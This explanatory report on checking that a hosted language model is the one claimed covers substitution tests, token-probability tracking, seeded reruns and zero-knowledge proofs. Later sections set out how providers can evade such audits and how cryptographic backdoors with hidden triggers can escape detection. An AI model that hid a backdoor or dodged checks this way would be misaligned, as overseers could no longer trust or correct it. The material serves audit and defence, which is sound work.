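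Outsiders can seldom do that analysis because so much is secret. AMD has published nothing about how it protects the root secret, so Shen and Qin had to reconstruct the mechanism. Gu and colleagues had to fill some gaps about NVIDIA's GPUs with reasoned guesses. A GPU's firmware can change what its circuits do, so even perfect images of the circuits wouldn't be enough to show what the GPU does.

Counterfeit parts also make inspection harder. Most are old chips with new markings, or rejects sold as good. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office bought 16 electronic parts from online sellers and found that none was legitimate. Four had part numbers that the office had invented. A counterfeit usually has no malicious purpose, but it gives different measurements from a genuine part, so an inspector can't easily distinguish fraud from sabotage. If a counterfeit gets into the set of chips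 that the inspector treats as clean, comparisons with that set will be wrong.

Processors and GPUs with certified keys are harder to fake because a counterfeit can't produce the maker's certificate without a stolen key. The small parts around them, such as flash chips, memory modules and power controllers, are a greater risk because they often have no key. The clinic group can ask the hosting company to buy these parts only from the manufacturer or its authorised dealers and to record the serial number of every part it replaces.

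## Testing from the outputs which model is answering

An inspector who can't trust a machine, or even get physical access to it, can still send it questions and compare its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. The clinic group can do this by running a second copy of its open-weight model elsewhere. A customer of a closed model needs another source of trusted answers, such as the developer's own service.

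### Asking the model what it is

A model's answer to "Which model are you?" is poor evidence of which model is running. The answer comes from patterns in the training text and from the operator's system prompt, not from a check of the model's files. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put such questions to four open-weight models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* At best, the answers identified the model's family and developer. Answers about its size or numerical precision were right less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt with a false identity made the models much less likely to name their real family. A wrong name doesn't prove substitution either, because models learn from text that includes other models' answers.

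Comparing answers word for word doesn't work well either. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models, always taking the most probable token. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the local copies.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned the comparison into a statistical test. For a prompt x, the trusted copy gives each possible answer y with probability P(y|x), and the service gives it with probability Q(y|x). The inspector collects answers from both and tests the hypothesis that P = Q by checking whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

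To measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are, the test counts the positions where they have the same token. It then computes

D = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average within the service's set) − 2 × (average between the sets)

If one model produced all the answers, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two of the service's answers at 14, and a trusted answer and a service answer at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

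To find out whether 6 is large, the inspector can shuffle the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recompute D each time. If 20 shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the *p-value* is 2%. An inspector who rejects the hypothesis whenever the p-value is below 5% will wrongly accuse about one honest service in 20.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. It had a median *power* (detection rate) of 77.4% against models altered by lower numerical precision or by watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the text. The test almost always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. It rarely distinguished 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

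They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that didn't fit Meta's weights at either 16 or 32 bits. Some were further from the original than an entirely different model would have been. This doesn't prove fraud, because a fault in the serving code could have the same effect. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but according to the paper, none of the companies knew about the research before publication.

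### What these tests miss

A dishonest provider can save money with changes that are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the original versions of four models from 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. Exam-style tests did little better. On one general-knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

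They also tried Gao and colleagues' test on 8-bit versions. For the smaller models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time, far below the 77.4% median, which also covers cruder changes such as 4-bit weights.

A provider can also use the cheaper model for only some requests. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version of a larger model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is the same as its false-alarm rate for an honest provider. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider.

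### Newer tests that need only text

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings. They choose their own *temperature*, which controls how varied the choice of tokens is, and many add penalties for repetition or a default system prompt. A test that ignores these differences will either flag honest providers or need a threshold so high that it misses dishonest ones.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the trusted copy. A token's surprise, s, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the trusted copy gives it. At each position t, H is the average surprise to expect and σ² is its variance. The score for a whole answer is

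z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

If an answer's total surprise is 110, when the trusted copy's own answers would average 80 with a standard deviation of 8, then z = 3.75. The test goes as follows:

1. Send 200 ordinary prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero.
3. Count the answers that still score above 3.
4. Compare the count with the highest threshold needed for the trusted copy under 16 to 19 honest combinations of settings.

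The second step works because an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution produces a few odd ones. Across 26 ordinary honest services, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The results below are for services that claim to run the model Qwen3.8-27B but answer 10% of requests with something else:

| Substitute | Detected from short answers | Detected from long answers |
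|---|---|---|
| Model from another family | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous version, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows are for the same old model, so whether the test detects a substitute can depend on how it is served. The test also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Two hundred requests cost less than 16 cents and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. However, the inspector needs the weights of the claimed model.

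For closed models, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller with the developer's own service by repeatedly asking each to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Language models can't choose evenly and pick certain numbers more often than others, as *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. An audit took 250 requests and cost at most 5 cents for the models priced. It detected most complete substitutions among 16 models, but small changes to the settings could also make a service fail the audit.

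The test can't determine which kind of change occurred. This is a drawback for someone accusing a reseller of fraud, but it matters less to the clinic group, which approved both the weights and the settings and wants to know if either has changed.

Resellers can easily recognise unusual prompts and send them to the real model. They can also switch models partway through a conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) warns that keeping the claimed model's earlier text in the conversation can help hide the switch. To detect it, a tester can give the official model the same conversation and compare its next answers with the suspect model's. This method detected 81% of switches between closed models.

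Substitution seems to be a problem among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints (individual models on offer) from three such services, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a failed check is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that a pass applies only to the period of the test.

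### Using token probabilities

Some services return the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the text. These provide much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send only the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this several times, average the logarithm of each candidate's probability, and compare the averages with earlier ones:

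S = average over all candidate tokens of |earlier average − later average|

Shuffling the results gives a p-value, as in Gao and colleagues' test. One letter of output can be enough because retraining a model or lowering its precision usually changes almost all the weights, which affects the answers even to unrelated prompts.

In trials with small changes to five models, the method scored a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 67.0% for Gao and colleagues' test and would be 50% for guessing. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The two companies that replied to their questions declined to give details.

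Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services, returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) worked around this in a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by searching for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At the lowest temperature, the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, so that the service returns the same token every time.

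Suppose an inspector has five such prompts, each giving its two tokens equally often, and sends each one three times. An unchanged model gives the same token all three times on a given prompt with probability ¼, and does so on all five prompts with probability (¼)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirmed one, in which a 14-billion-parameter model had replaced a 7-billion-parameter one under the same name.

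The clinic group can get token probabilities from its own serving software, so it could use the cheaper method. Neither method is likely to find a carefully targeted edit. The smallest change tested in the follow-up removed about one weight in a million, but a subtle edit to the group's model might change only one in 70 million.

### Rerunning requests on a trusted machine

Statistical tests assess a service's general behaviour. To check a particular answer, the clinic group can rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model. The two answers would normally differ because tokens are chosen at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving both machines the same *seed*, a number that determines all the random choices.

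Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

With a shared seed the noise is identical on both machines, so any disagreement must come from the model's scores or the settings. The check has four steps:

1. The server records the prompt, the seed and its answer.
2. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the trusted copy. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer, because the copy can process all the tokens at once.
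3. At each position, the checker subtracts the total for the server's token from the highest total.
4. The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a tolerance.

If the trusted copy's top token has a total of 12.40 and the token the server returned has 12.38, the gap of 0.02 could be a rounding difference, but a gap of 5 would need another explanation. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost every time.

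The checker should choose the seed, because a dishonest operator could try many seeds until one produced a convenient answer. The choice of which requests to rerun should also be random and secret. As with sampling chips, about 300 random reruns would probably find a problem that affects 1% of answers. The clinic group could rerun one letter in 100 for about 0.3% more computing time, though it would need a trusted machine that can hold the model and is allowed to process patient records.

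Unlike test questions, reruns can also check a specific answer from real use. If a patient was harmed after receiving bad advice, the clinic group could rerun that exact request to see whether the approved model would have given the same answer.

The server can also record some of the model's internal values for the checker to recompute. *TOPLOC* (2025) compresses the largest of these values into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 3 KB for a 400-token letter. It reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its tolerance, which is the same for all models, failed to detect lower-precision weights. They also point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the genuine model and record valid internal values. The records therefore show that the model processed the text, but not that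 it chose the words.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used *TOPLOC* to check answers from untrusted computers while training a model. Checking an answer was up to 100 times faster than generating it. Contributors lost rewards if an answer failed, and they didn't know which answers would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest every time.

### Why honest copies disagree, and how to set a tolerance

Identical software on identical GPUs can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process requests in batches, whose size can vary with how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to a large model 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Some models also route each token through only part of the network,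 and that route can depend on other people's requests in the batch.

The checker sets the tolerance by running the approved model on trusted machines and measuring how far honest results differ. If 99% of honest batches have an average gap below 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of honest batches. Allowing more kinds of hardware widens the range of honest results, so more changes can go unnoticed. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU for one model, they had difficulty detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much better with matching GPUs.

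*Deterministic inference* removes most of this problem. The software performs additions in the same order whatever the batch size, so the same model, code and type of GPU give identical results. The checker can then require an exact match and investigate if even one token differs. The clinic group could do this with a second server of the same type. An outside auditor comparing companies with different chips and software would still need to allow for some differences.

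### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let the customer check an answer without a trusted copy of the model. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, the provider sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof, and the weights stay secret.

Such a proof takes a long time to create. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 400-token letter would take 12 days to prove. An earlier system takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. If every token needs a separate pass, a 2,000-token answer takes over 18 days. Proving a single pass over the finished answer should take far less time, but even 13 minutes is a long wait, and the clinic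 group's model is more than five times as large.

These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems may be faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to keep up with a model that generates several tokens a second. For now, rerunning a sample of requests is much more practical for anyone who has the weights.

### Anthropic's faults of 2025

Even an operator may be slow to notice that its system differs from the intended one. Three faults degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, and they were hard to separate because they overlapped.

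The first was the misrouting that grew from 0.8% to 16% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, between 5 and 31 August. About 30% of users of Anthropic's coding tool had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, their later requests were likely to go to the same one.

The second began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips. It sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code. The compiler fault was older, but a workaround from December 2024 had hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

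Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to detect the problem. Its tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also varied between platforms, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change that day in how traffic was distributed. Anthropic announced on 12 September that it had found the causes, according to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

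An outside test might not have done better at first. On average, 200 test requests would have included fewer than two misrouted ones when the misrouting rate was 0.8%, and 32 when it was 16%. But because users tended to stay on the same server, all 200 requests from one account could have gone to healthy servers. An inspector should therefore spread the tests over several accounts and days. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

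### Backdoors that tests can't find

Comparing a system with a trusted copy can't reveal a flaw that both contain. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger known to the attacker. If someone planted one before the developer published the weights, the clinic group's hashes would match, and the output of a rerun on the trusted copy would agree with the server's.

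Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how hard such a backdoor can be to find, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their first result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a step that looks for a digital signature hidden in small details of the input:

new model(x) = the attacker's answer, if x contains a valid signature; otherwise, old model(x)

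An inspector who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference. The proof assumes that nobody can do this in a feasible time, and the security of signed software depends on the same assumption. Someone with access to the model's internals might still notice the step that checks signatures.

The second result covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of learning, in which a layer of random numbers transforms the input and training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a specially designed distribution, and distinguishing it from the ordinary one would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Developers don't train language models this way, so the result doesn't prove that a language model can contain a backdoor that someone with its weights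 couldn't detect.

In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. An inspector with the weights might notice something odd but couldn't work out the trigger. In the same year, Goldwasser and others showed how to neutralise some backdoors without detecting them. One of their methods gives the model randomly altered versions of the input and calculates the answer from its outputs, so the trigger never reaches the model intact. Their proofs cover only certain mathematically simple tasks, which don't include writing letters about patients.

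Ordinary testing can miss even a backdoor that uses no cryptography. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a ten-token trigger could be any of about 10⁵¹ sequences. If the clinic group tests 10,000 typical prompts and finds no problem, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts would cause one. But an attacker could deliberately put the trigger in a referral letter that the model has to summarise.

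A second model from an unrelated developer would probably not respond to the same trigger. The clinic group could run both models on requests that involve drug doses or urgent symptoms, and have a clinician review any disagreement. Most disagreements would be harmless, so the group would have to limit this check to cases where a mistake could do serious harm.
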